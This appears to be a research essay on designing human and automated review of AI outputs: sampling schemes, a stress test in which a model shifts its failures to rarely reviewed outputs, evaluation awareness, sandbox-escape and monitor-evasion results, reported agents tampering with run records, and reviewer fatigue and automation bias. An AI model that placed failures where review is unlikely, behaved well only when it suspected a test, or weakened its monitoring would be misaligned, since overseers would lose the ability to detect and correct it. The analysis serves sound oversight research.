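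Researchers have studied the same difficulty with people who adjust a job or loan application to suit the system that judges it. Balcan and Beyhaghi (2025) point out in *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* that these adjustments are all or nothing. Applicants make the full adjustment if acceptance is worth even slightly more to them than the effort, and otherwise make none, so a small change in the rule can cause a large jump in behaviour. Standard learning methods that make a limited number of mistakes on unadjusted applications can cycle forever on adjusted ones without finding a perfect rule, even when one exists.

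### All 76 failures in the low group

Suppose all 76 failures in the running example move to the low group, where they make up 0.95% of the outputs. The failure rate of the whole pool is still 0.76%, and the overseer keeps using the old designs. The table shows how each design performs before and after the move.

| Method | Failures found before | Failures found after | Typical error before (points) | Typical error after (points) |
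|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-score, weighted | 32 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Top-score with a check on the low group | 31.6 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.74 |
| Neyman | 6.8 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Uniform | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Top-score review finds nothing, so its estimate is zero every day. Its typical error is slightly smaller than the Neyman design's, but the error is the same each time, so averaging over a year would not reduce it.

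The Neyman design is still unbiased, because every output still has a known chance of review. But it assigns only 90 reviews to the 8,000 outputs in the low group, so each failure found there counts as 89 failures, compared with 50 under uniform sampling. On 42% of days the reviewers find no failures, so the estimate is zero. The design was the most precise unbiased one for the old failure rates, but it is now less precise than uniform sampling.

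Uniform sampling performs as before because it gives every output the same chance of review. The inclusion probabilities of the 10,000 outputs add up to 200, so they average 2%. Unequal probabilities would leave some outputs below 2%, and a model could put its failures there, so no other rule can guarantee each failure a 2% chance of review. This matches the result for inspection games in which all violations are equally serious.

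The guarantee is modest, since more than 74 of the 76 failures still go unread. Even an overseer who knew about the move and spent all 200 reviews on the low group would find only 1.9 failures a day, with a standard error of 0.55 points.

Prediction-powered inference also stays valid, because it corrects the AI rater with a random sample. Suppose the better of the two raters described earlier accepts all 76 failures and still wrongly rejects 20 acceptable outputs. The standard error rises from 0.44 points to 0.69, which is higher than with the human verdicts alone. With the adjustable weight from *PPI++*, the overseer would soon give the rater almost no influence, and the standard error would fall to about 0.61.

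### When the high group suddenly looks safe

A move this large would show up in the reviews. The Neyman design includes 16 reviews of the high group, and if 30% of that group were still failures, the chance of finding none would be about 0.3%. An overseer who only added the new verdicts to the old ones could miss the change, because if the 30% estimate rests on 1,000 earlier reviews, 16 reviews that find no failures lower it only to 29.5%. The overseer should therefore also check whether each day's verdicts are plausible under the old rates.

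If reviews of the high group find surprisingly few failures, the model may have improved, or its failures may have moved to the low group. Only reviews of the low group can distinguish between these explanations. Being 95% confident that the low group's failure rate is below 0.95% would require about 314 reviews there without a failure, which would take three and a half days under the Neyman design. If only a few serious failures moved and the common minor ones stayed, the high group's results would look normal.

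### Harmless cases that attract reviews

Experimental design ignores harm, so it can assign reviews to outputs that are uncertain but harmless. Suppose 300 of the day's outputs are jokes that half of all reviewers would reject as tasteless. The verdict on each joke has an entropy of 1 bit, more than the verdict on any output in the high group, so an overseer who ranked outputs by entropy would use all 200 reviews on jokes.

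BALD can discount the jokes, but not a type of task that nobody has reviewed. Suppose the pool contains 20 harmless but unfamiliar types of task. After ten clean reviews of one type, an eleventh would still yield 0.05 bits of information, about eight times as much as a review of a familiar type. The 20 types would use up the whole day's budget. This could happen by accident after a product launch. But a model's outputs also determine what looks unfamiliar, so a strategic model could influence where the reviews go.

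Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, tested a similar weakness in a simple classifier that learns by requesting labels for the cases it is least sure about. Earlier work had shown that an adversary could make such a classifier less accurate by adding cases to the pool it chooses from, but the attack seemed to depend on people labelling the added cases wrongly. Miller and colleagues found that the attack could work even when every label was right, because the labels went to unrepresentative cases.

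Their defence was to mix selection rules, so that the classifier didn't always request a label for the most uncertain case. The adversary's cases then received fewer labels, and the classifier learned about as quickly and accurately as before. The experiments used synthetic data and images of digits, so they don't show how much mixing would reduce the efficiency of AI oversight. Miller and colleagues also criticise earlier studies for assuming that the adversary knows the classifier exactly. That objection is weaker for an AI agent that works inside the company that monitors it, since the agent may come across descriptions of the monitoring.

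Balcan and Beyhaghi show that learning from a few chosen labels can work even when everyone is strategic. Their algorithm needs roughly a fixed number of extra labels each time it halves its error, as the best methods do with honest data. It requests labels only for applicants the current rule rejects. The rejected applications are honest, because anyone who could have gained acceptance by adjusting their application would have done so.

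In AI oversight, this would mean reviewing only outputs that the monitor flags, the policy that finds none of the 76 failures. The approach works in Balcan and Beyhaghi's setting because they assume that applicants' true features are spread evenly in all directions, so every mistake among the accepted applicants has a mirror image among the rejected ones. Their learner also knows how hard it is for applicants to adjust their features, and can raise the acceptance threshold enough to compensate. An overseer can't rely on this symmetry and doesn't know how hard it is for a model to make a failure look acceptable.

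### False risk scores in value calculations

A value-of-information rule uses each output's probability of failure to calculate the value of reviewing it, so a wrong probability gives a wrong value. Suppose an output has a 50% chance of failure but a score of 2%. With the losses used earlier, the overseer calculates that a review is worth 2 and releases the output unread. The expected loss from that release is 50, so a review was actually worth 25 times the calculated value.

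The same thing happens to the whole pool when the failures move to outputs the overseer doesn't review. The overseer still reviews the high group and 100 outputs from the middle group, and expects a loss of 4,400. The actual loss is 7,600, because all 76 failures go out. The middle-group reviews, which seemed to be worth 2 each, are worth nothing. The high-group reviews are worth 10 each instead of 7, but only because the overseer would otherwise have withheld 100 acceptable outputs because of false scores.

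A sensitivity analysis that varies only the costs would not reveal the problem, and one that varies the failure rates one at a time could also miss it. If the overseer raised only the low group's rate, to 0.95%, a review there would be worth 0.95, still less than the 2 for a middle-group review, so the plan would appear sound. The plan changes only if the middle group's rate falls at the same time, as happens when failures move from one group to another.

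### How often current models suspect a test

Whether this applies today depends partly on whether models can tell when someone is checking them. Most of the evidence concerns tests, not routine reviews of ordinary work. A model has evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a model that has this awareness and can deceive could look harmless in tests and act differently in use.

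*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's finding that many properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

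Anthropic's account of Mythos 5.2 uses a different measure. In its automated audit, an investigator model with access to the tested model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge model scored the signs of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that this awareness was connected to a particular choice the tested model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, which were 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

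The 96% and the 43% come from different scenarios and measure different things. A model may consider that it is in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. Even the 43% doesn't show that the model hid anything, since its choice might have been to refuse a harmful request or to point out that the situation looked artificial. In its guidance for Claude, Anthropic allows it to mention such suspicions but asks it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is watching. Anthropic still rates the risk from misalignment as low. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the model's system card.

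Awareness is also hard to measure. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes that asking a model whether it is being tested may lead it to suspect that it is. The model's explanation of its behaviour may also not match the real cause. Researchers can instead look for signs of awareness inside the model, as Anthropic did, but they must interpret those signs. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among the limitations of its assessment the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

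### Whether models act on the suspicion

How strongly a clean test result suggests that a model is safe depends heavily on whether the model only suspects it is being tested or also acts on that suspicion. Suppose the overseer thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that an unsafe model would misbehave in 10% of test scenarios. If the model passes 50 tests, the probability that it is unsafe falls from 50% to about 0.5%.

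Now suppose that an unsafe model would behave well whenever it suspected a test, and that it would suspect one 96% of the time. It would misbehave in only 0.4% of scenarios, so 50 clean tests would reduce the probability that the model is unsafe only to 45%. Matching the original evidence would take about 1,300 clean tests. If suspecting a test did not change the model's behaviour, the 50 tests would be as informative as before, however often it suspected one.

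UK AISI can't yet say which case applies. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. In a later round of testing, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage unprompted. But all the models it tested could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked to, so it couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested had affected the result.

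The most direct way to measure the effect is to change the awareness and see whether behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal signs of awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's findings, the model then cooperated more with misuse, but deception and power-seeking, which matter more here, changed little. Cheema objects that Anthropic's system card for the newer Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of the effect's size or direction in that model.

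A model that thinks a situation is artificial may also behave worse, so the direction of the effect isn't obvious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs of AISI's cybersecurity challenge. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised deserves less weight.

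XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is improved training or greater awareness of being tested. The difference matters to an overseer because better training should improve behaviour in ordinary use too, whereas greater awareness might improve only the test results.

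OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网科技. This leaves monitors and reviewers with less to read, though writing less isn't misconduct. It also complicates the advice from audit games to announce the odds of inspection, because an announcement may discourage violations but also reduce the evidence of those that still happen.

### What developers have seen in real use

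In March 2026, OpenAI stated that it had not detected any real-world scheming by its internal coding agents, although its monitor could have missed the worst cases. OpenAI has since reported, according to 凤凰网科技, that agents tried to tamper with the records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents' written reasoning was still transparent in these cases, so they differ from the hidden strategy that people fear most. METR found no evidence of successful tampering with the reasoning.

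In the METR article *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) judges that current AI systems are still relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers. Recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs. In one case at OpenAI, the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to review the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Someone noticed each of these incidents, so they can't show how many others went unnoticed.

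Current models therefore often recognise tests and sometimes change their behaviour, but nobody has shown that they arrange their failures around a review rule. The example with all 76 failures in the low group is a stress test for review rules, not a description of today's models. Such behaviour is still worth preparing for, because the overseer can notice it only if the defences are in place before it appears.

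### Secret draws from ordinary use

A test puts the model in a constructed situation, which may contain clues that it is a test, whereas a review of ordinary work uses outputs the model was producing anyway. If the overseer draws the sample after the day's outputs are complete, the selected outputs were produced under the same conditions as the rest. The model can be told that 2% of its work gets reviewed, but it has no way to predict which outputs will be selected.

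The estimate from such a sample is therefore valid whether or not the model treats its outputs as tests. If it treats every output as a test and behaves well throughout, the failure rate in the whole pool is low, and the sample will reflect that. If it treats none of them as tests, the sample will include failures in proportion to their frequency in the pool. Evaluation awareness distorts the results only when the reviewed cases look different from the unreviewed ones.

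Serious situations are rare in ordinary use. If an agent has an opportunity to sabotage safety research once in 10,000 tasks, 200 random reviews a day would include one such task every 50 days on average. The overseer therefore still needs tests to see what a model does in those situations. Random reviews are useful for checking the tests, by comparing failure rates in testing and ordinary use for kinds of task that occur in both. A much higher rate in ordinary use would be a reason to distrust clean test results, though differences between the tasks might also explain it.

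### A minimum chance of review

If every output has at least a chance *r* of review, reviewers will on average see at least a fraction *r* of the failures, wherever those failures are. The Neyman design gives each low-group output a 1.1% chance, so it finds an average of at least 0.9 of the 76 moved failures. Top-score review with 20 checks of the low group gives each output there a 0.25% chance and finds an average of at least 0.2. Reserving 20 reviews for uniform draws would find one of the moved failures about every six and a half days.

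With the earlier design of 100 reviews for the high group and 100 drawn at random from the rest, reviewers would find about 0.8 moved failures a day, half as many as with uniform sampling. The overseer can raise the floor when the model shows signs of adapting, such as a sudden absence of failures in the high group.

The floor protects only outputs in the pool. Work by an unmonitored sub-agent has no chance of review, as in the case at Anthropic where a sub-agent deleted jobs on a computing cluster. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and check, among other things, that monitors cover every internal use. The floor also doesn't help if the reviewer reads an altered transcript. Rein argues that companies should treat the systems that record and display agents' work as critical to security,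 and the agents' own transcripts as untrusted.

### Several monitors that differ

A second monitor can catch failures that the first one scores low if it makes different mistakes. The monitor in the running example originally flags 39% of failures. Three monitors with that detection rate and independent errors would together flag 77%, while three copies of one monitor would still flag 39%. The extra monitors also raise more false alarms. If each monitor raised 70 false alarms with little overlap, the overseer would have about 267 flagged outputs and only 200 reviews.

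Real monitors are unlikely to be independent of the models they monitor. As monika_j and Hobbhahn note, developers often build monitors from their own internal models, which may share training data and weaknesses with the models being monitored. OpenAI's use of older models alongside its newest one adds some variety, but they all come from the same company. Monitors from another developer would probably differ more, but using them would expose confidential work to an outside system.

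Monitors can also differ in whether they read only an agent's actions or its reasoning as well. AISI's results suggest that both sources are becoming less reliable. In one experiment, researchers told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. The figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the result measures what the model can do when told to rather than what it tends to do.

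Written reasoning has also become less informative. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. A model that needs to write less can do more work that doesn't appear in its written reasoning.

AISI nevertheless considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning to carry out. In the sandbox experiment, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Varied monitors therefore remain a good way to catch failures, but a failure that every monitor scores low will reach a reviewer only by random selection.

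## Errors by human reviewers

Most of the calculations so far treat a reviewer's verdict as correct. Real reviewers make errors, which can be described by a detection rate (the share of failures they reject) and a false-alarm rate (the share of acceptable outputs they reject). If these rates are 70% and 5%, a rejection in the high group of the running example raises the chance of failure from 30% to 86%, and an acceptance lowers it to 12%. The review yields 0.34 bits of information about the output, instead of the 0.88 bits that an error-free review would yield. In the low group, a reviewer who read all 8,000 outputs would reject about six of the eight failures and 400 acceptable outputs, so about 1.4% of the rejections would be correct.

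Reviewer errors can make a review useless for deciding whether to withhold an output. With the losses used earlier, the overseer should withhold any output with more than a 9.1% chance of failure. An output in the high group is still above 9.1% after a reviewer accepts it, so the overseer should withhold it whatever the verdict. Errors therefore reduce the value of a review from 7 to zero in the high group, and from 2 to 0.9 in the middle group.

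False alarms do the most damage to measurement. Reviewers with these error rates would reject 5.5% of a uniform random sample, about seven times the true failure rate. An overseer who knows both error rates can correct for this:

failure rate = (rejection rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

But with 200 reviews, the standard error rises from 0.61 to 2.5 percentage points. The correction is also sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 4% and the overseer assumed 5%, the average estimate would be below zero.

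### Rare failures

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose.

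The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images. A third of all the images had known answers, and people received feedback on those. When 20% of the known-answer images also showed cancerous cells, people giving yes-or-no answers missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. Raising that share to 50% reduced misses and increased false alarms, although the unlabelled images were the same.

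Asking for probabilities also helped, because the researchers could correct the answers afterwards. They used the known-answer images to fit a correction, first for each person and then for the average of nine people. Correcting only each person's answers increased misses, and the averages of the corrected answers were too low. In one set of these averages, about 75% of the images that scored between 29% and 43% were cancerous. Correcting the averages as well reduced misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms, even when only 20% of the known-answer images were cancerous.

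Judging a cell takes far less time than reading an agent's transcript, so these rates may not carry over. But failures in the running example are much rarer, at 0.76%, so reviewers who read random samples in a separate queue would see one failure in about 130 outputs. If the overseer instead mixed 20 random outputs into a queue of 180 suspicious ones, without labeling them, about 16% of the queue would be failures. That should help reviewers stay alert when they read the random outputs too.

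### Long queues

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code changes written by AI agents, comparing the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews.

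Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers with growing backlogs got used to approving. The size of the code changes stayed about the same, and approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell. But the researchers did not directly measure code quality. If the agents improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more and comment less.

If reviewers do tire, sending them more cases can let more failures through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 50 reviews and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer received all 125 actions in the test, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when the reviewer received only the riskiest 72% of actions. This result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, which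 nobody has measured for this kind of work.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds that limit, the organisation should slow the work down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

### When an AI has already given its opinion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. One randomized trial tested for it in 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician, the physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT, which gave one group sound advice and the other advice with deliberate errors. About 70% used it. Patel's newsletter summary reports that the group with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 14 points lower.

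Experience somewhat protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

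Physicians also miss errors when they edit AI-written text. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, so the detection rate was 25% to 35%.

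Researching an AI's answer doesn't always help people notice that it is wrong. In experiments reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people judged the answers of a model they knew to be right most of the time. After looking for evidence online, they became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. In another experiment, reading the model's arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall.

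An AI's opinion can still improve verdicts on average if the AI is usually right. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI advice led junior doctors to change 4.1% of their diagnoses from wrong to right and 1.5% from right to wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial in real clinics, found no detectable sign in doctors' notes that they had copied the chatbot's assessments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

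Even a perfectly rational reviewer may check less after receiving advice. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that this can't make decisions worse on average if there are only two possible states of the world, such as acceptable and unacceptable. With three or more states, advice can make the reviewer confident enough to skip a check that would have improved the decision. For instance, a summary that points to a minor fault could stop a reviewer from looking for sabotage.

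These dangers are greatest for outputs that a monitor wrongly scores as safe. The overseer can reduce the dangers by hiding the suspicion score and the monitor's summary until the reviewer has recorded a first verdict. This slows reviews, since reviewers may use the summary to find the relevant part of a long transcript.

### Why careful checking stops paying

Better AI also weakens the incentive to check carefully. When failures are rare, a reviewer who accepts everything is almost always right, so making careful work worthwhile for reviewers costs more as the AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes this as the human-AI contracting paradox, a term from researchers Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon.

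Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, work this out for a person who can correct an AI's answers. In a simple version of their model, a person who catches a share *e* of the AI's errors bears a cost of *e*²/2 in effort. If the AI is wrong with probability *p* and each correct final answer earns a payment *R*, the person's expected gain is

*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2.

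The reviewer's expected payoff is largest when the detection rate *e* equals *pR*, where *p* is the AI's error rate and *R* is the payment per correct answer. To get a detection rate of 70%, the employer must pay 0.7/*p* per correct answer, which is 7 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time and 92 if it is wrong 0.76% of the time. The reviewer's effort costs only about 0.25 in either case. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme that rewards only accuracy, the payment must grow without limit as errors become rarer.

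### Sentinel tasks

Yin and colleagues propose planting sentinel tasks, in which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong and the employer knows the correct answer. Each task is a sentinel with probability *ρ*, and the person earns a bonus *b* for getting a sentinel right. They can't tell which tasks are sentinels, so they have to check them all. In the simple model, they choose an effort of *e* = *ρb*, regardless of how rarely the AI makes real errors. If 10% of tasks are sentinels, a bonus of 7 gives a detection rate of 70%. The expected bonus is then 0.49 per task, compared with a payment of 92 for each correct answer.

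Besides the bonus, the employer pays a fixed amount for each task and bears the cost of making the sentinels. Sentinels also take up reviewing time without revealing anything about the real outputs. If *w* is the fixed payment per task and sentinels cost almost nothing to make, the share that gives the most precise estimate for a given budget is

*ρ* = [√(*w*(*w* + *b*²)) − *w*] / *b*².

With a fixed payment of 1 and a bonus of 7, about 12% of reviews would be sentinels. In the running example, that is 25 of the 200 daily reviews, which would take 10 to 15 hours at the pace Singh and colleagues observed.

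In simulations with survey and protein data, combining sentinels with active sampling cut the budget needed for a given precision by 70% to 80%. But the simulated people responded to bonuses exactly as the model assumes, and real people may not. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check values that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, and offered half of them a bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect, but it was only £0.75, and people may already have been trying their best.

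The method also needs to change when reviewers give accept-or-reject verdicts. If every sentinel is a failure, a reviewer can collect all the bonuses by rejecting everything, so the overseer would have to plant acceptable outputs too or penalise false alarms.

Sentinels are useful even without a bonus, because they measure the detection rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known-bad outputs in the queue for this purpose. At 25 a day, a month of sentinels would measure a 70% detection rate with a standard error of 1.7 points. Sentinels also make failures more common in the queue, which may improve vigilance, as the known-answer images did for Epping and colleagues. Both benefits depend on sentinels that look like real failures, which are as hard to make as realistic synthetic attacks.

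### When to get a second opinion

An overseer who wants to catch failures should get second opinions on suspicious outputs that the first reviewer accepted. In the high group, the first reviewer accepts about 75 outputs, nine of which are failures. A second reviewer with the same detection rate and independent errors would catch six of the nine. Using those 75 reviews on new outputs from the middle group would catch only one failure. Second opinions are the better choice as long as the second reviewer catches at least 12% of the failures the first one missed.

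Second opinions also restore some of the lost value when the overseer can withhold outputs. A single review of a high-group output is worth nothing, but two independent reviews are together worth 3.6 if the overseer releases the output only when both reviewers accept it.

For measurement, the overseer should instead get second opinions on rejections. In a random sample of 200, the first reviewer rejects about 11 outputs, nearly all of them acceptable. If a second reviewer checks those 11 and the overseer counts only the outputs that both reject, the standard error falls from 2.5 percentage points to 1.1. A second opinion is just as important before a drastic decision. If the overseer paused the model after any rejection among 20 low-group outputs, false alarms alone would cause a pause on 64% of days.

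Majority votes are a poor way to combine verdicts on rare failures. If each reviewer independently catches 40% of failures, a majority of three catches 35%, while at least one of the three catches 78%. In the experiment where 10% of the cells were cancerous, Epping and colleagues found that a majority of seven people missed more cancerous cells than one person did on average. Rejecting an output whenever any reviewer objects avoids this problem but adds false alarms.

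These gains depend on reviewers making different mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors, and together the systems caught 93. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Human reviewers may help catch these. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught omissions about as often as other errors, although they missed most of both.

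### When to give fewer cases more time

The overseer could also halve the number of reviews and double the time for each. Under top-score review, 200 reviews at a 70% detection rate catch about 22 failures. If the overseer reviewed only the high group, 100 longer reviews would catch more if their detection rate exceeded 75%, because the second hundred reviews find so few failures. To match second opinions, the longer reviews would need a detection rate of over 90%. Under uniform sampling, halving the number of reviews would always catch fewer failures, because even perfect reviewers would see only half as many.

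Beck and colleagues found that people who took longer missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms, after accounting for differences such as age and attitudes to AI. The participants chose their own pace, so the extra time may not have caused either result.

Paperwork could reduce the number of errors reviewers catch. When Beck and colleagues required people to supply the right value for every answer they marked as wrong, people marked fewer answers as wrong, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. An overseer who requires a long report for each rejection but only a click for each acceptance may get the same result.

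### Choosing the reviewer

The best reviewer for one group of outputs may be a poor choice for another. The table shows the value of a single review in deciding whether to release or withhold an output, using the same losses as before.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Value in the high group | Value in the middle group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 7 | 2 |
| Lenient | 70% | 5% | 0 | 0.91 |
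| Strict | 90% | 15% | 2.95 | 0.33 |

The overseer should give the high group to the strict reviewer, whose acceptance is strong enough evidence to release an output. The lenient reviewer is better for the middle group, where most outputs are acceptable and false alarms cause most of the harm.

Reviewers also catch some types of error more often than others. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell of a table, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for the task. People sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, but also raised more false alarms. An overseer could use sentinels to measure these differences directly.

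*Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) shows that how well a reviewer does a task alone can be a misleading guide to how well it reviews. The reviewers were AI models checking another model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Two of them each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly on their own. As reviewers, one corrected 98 wrong answers but changed 122 right answers to wrong ones, which was worse than no review. The other corrected 93 and made 66 wrong.

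To find the best reviewer, the overseer has to establish the correct answer to some of the questions, which Bui and Mai call buying answer keys. Most keys are unnecessary, because a question on which all the reviewers agree can't change their ranking. Suppose two reviewers give different verdicts on 20 of 200 outputs. If the overseer investigates 15 of these and finds that the first reviewer was right on 11, that reviewer leads by seven, and the remaining five cases can't reverse the ranking.

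Bui and Mai's targeted audit tracks how far ahead of the current leader each rival could still end up. At each step it obtains the key that should reduce those possible leads the most, and it stops when no rival could end up more than one percentage point ahead. The table compares the average number of keys it needed with the averages for other ways of choosing them. The fixed order is the simple rule that worked best on separate practice questions, and the entropy rule chooses keys to reduce uncertainty about which option is best.

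| Method | Multiple-choice questions (700) | Numerical reports (256) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 599.0 | 247.7 |
| Best fixed order | 239.2 | 159.2 |
| Entropy rule | 250.6 | 154.3 |
| Targeted audit | 222.7 | 157.3 |

The targeted audit used 6.9% fewer keys than the best fixed order on the multiple-choice questions and 1.2% fewer on the numerical reports, where the entropy rule did better. Most of the saving over random order came from skipping the questions on which everyone agreed.

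On new multiple-choice questions, the option chosen by the targeted audit was 2.94 percentage points more accurate than the reviewer with the best solo score. Obtaining every answer key led to about the same accuracy, so the improvement came from judging reviewers on their reviews. Accuracy did not improve on the numerical reports. Human reviewers may differ from one another in other ways, but an overseer can compare them by the same method.

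Identifying the best reviewer doesn't show that the reviewer is good. In another test, Bui and Mai compared two methods of producing a figure for each of 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore. The methods gave different figures for only five reports, and both were wrong on all five, so checking those five proved that the methods were equally accurate. Checking all 48 showed that each method was right on only eight, and that both had given the same wrong figure on 35. An overseer who investigates only the outputs on which reviewers disagree would never find these shared errors, so some of the outputs on which they agree also need a thorough check.
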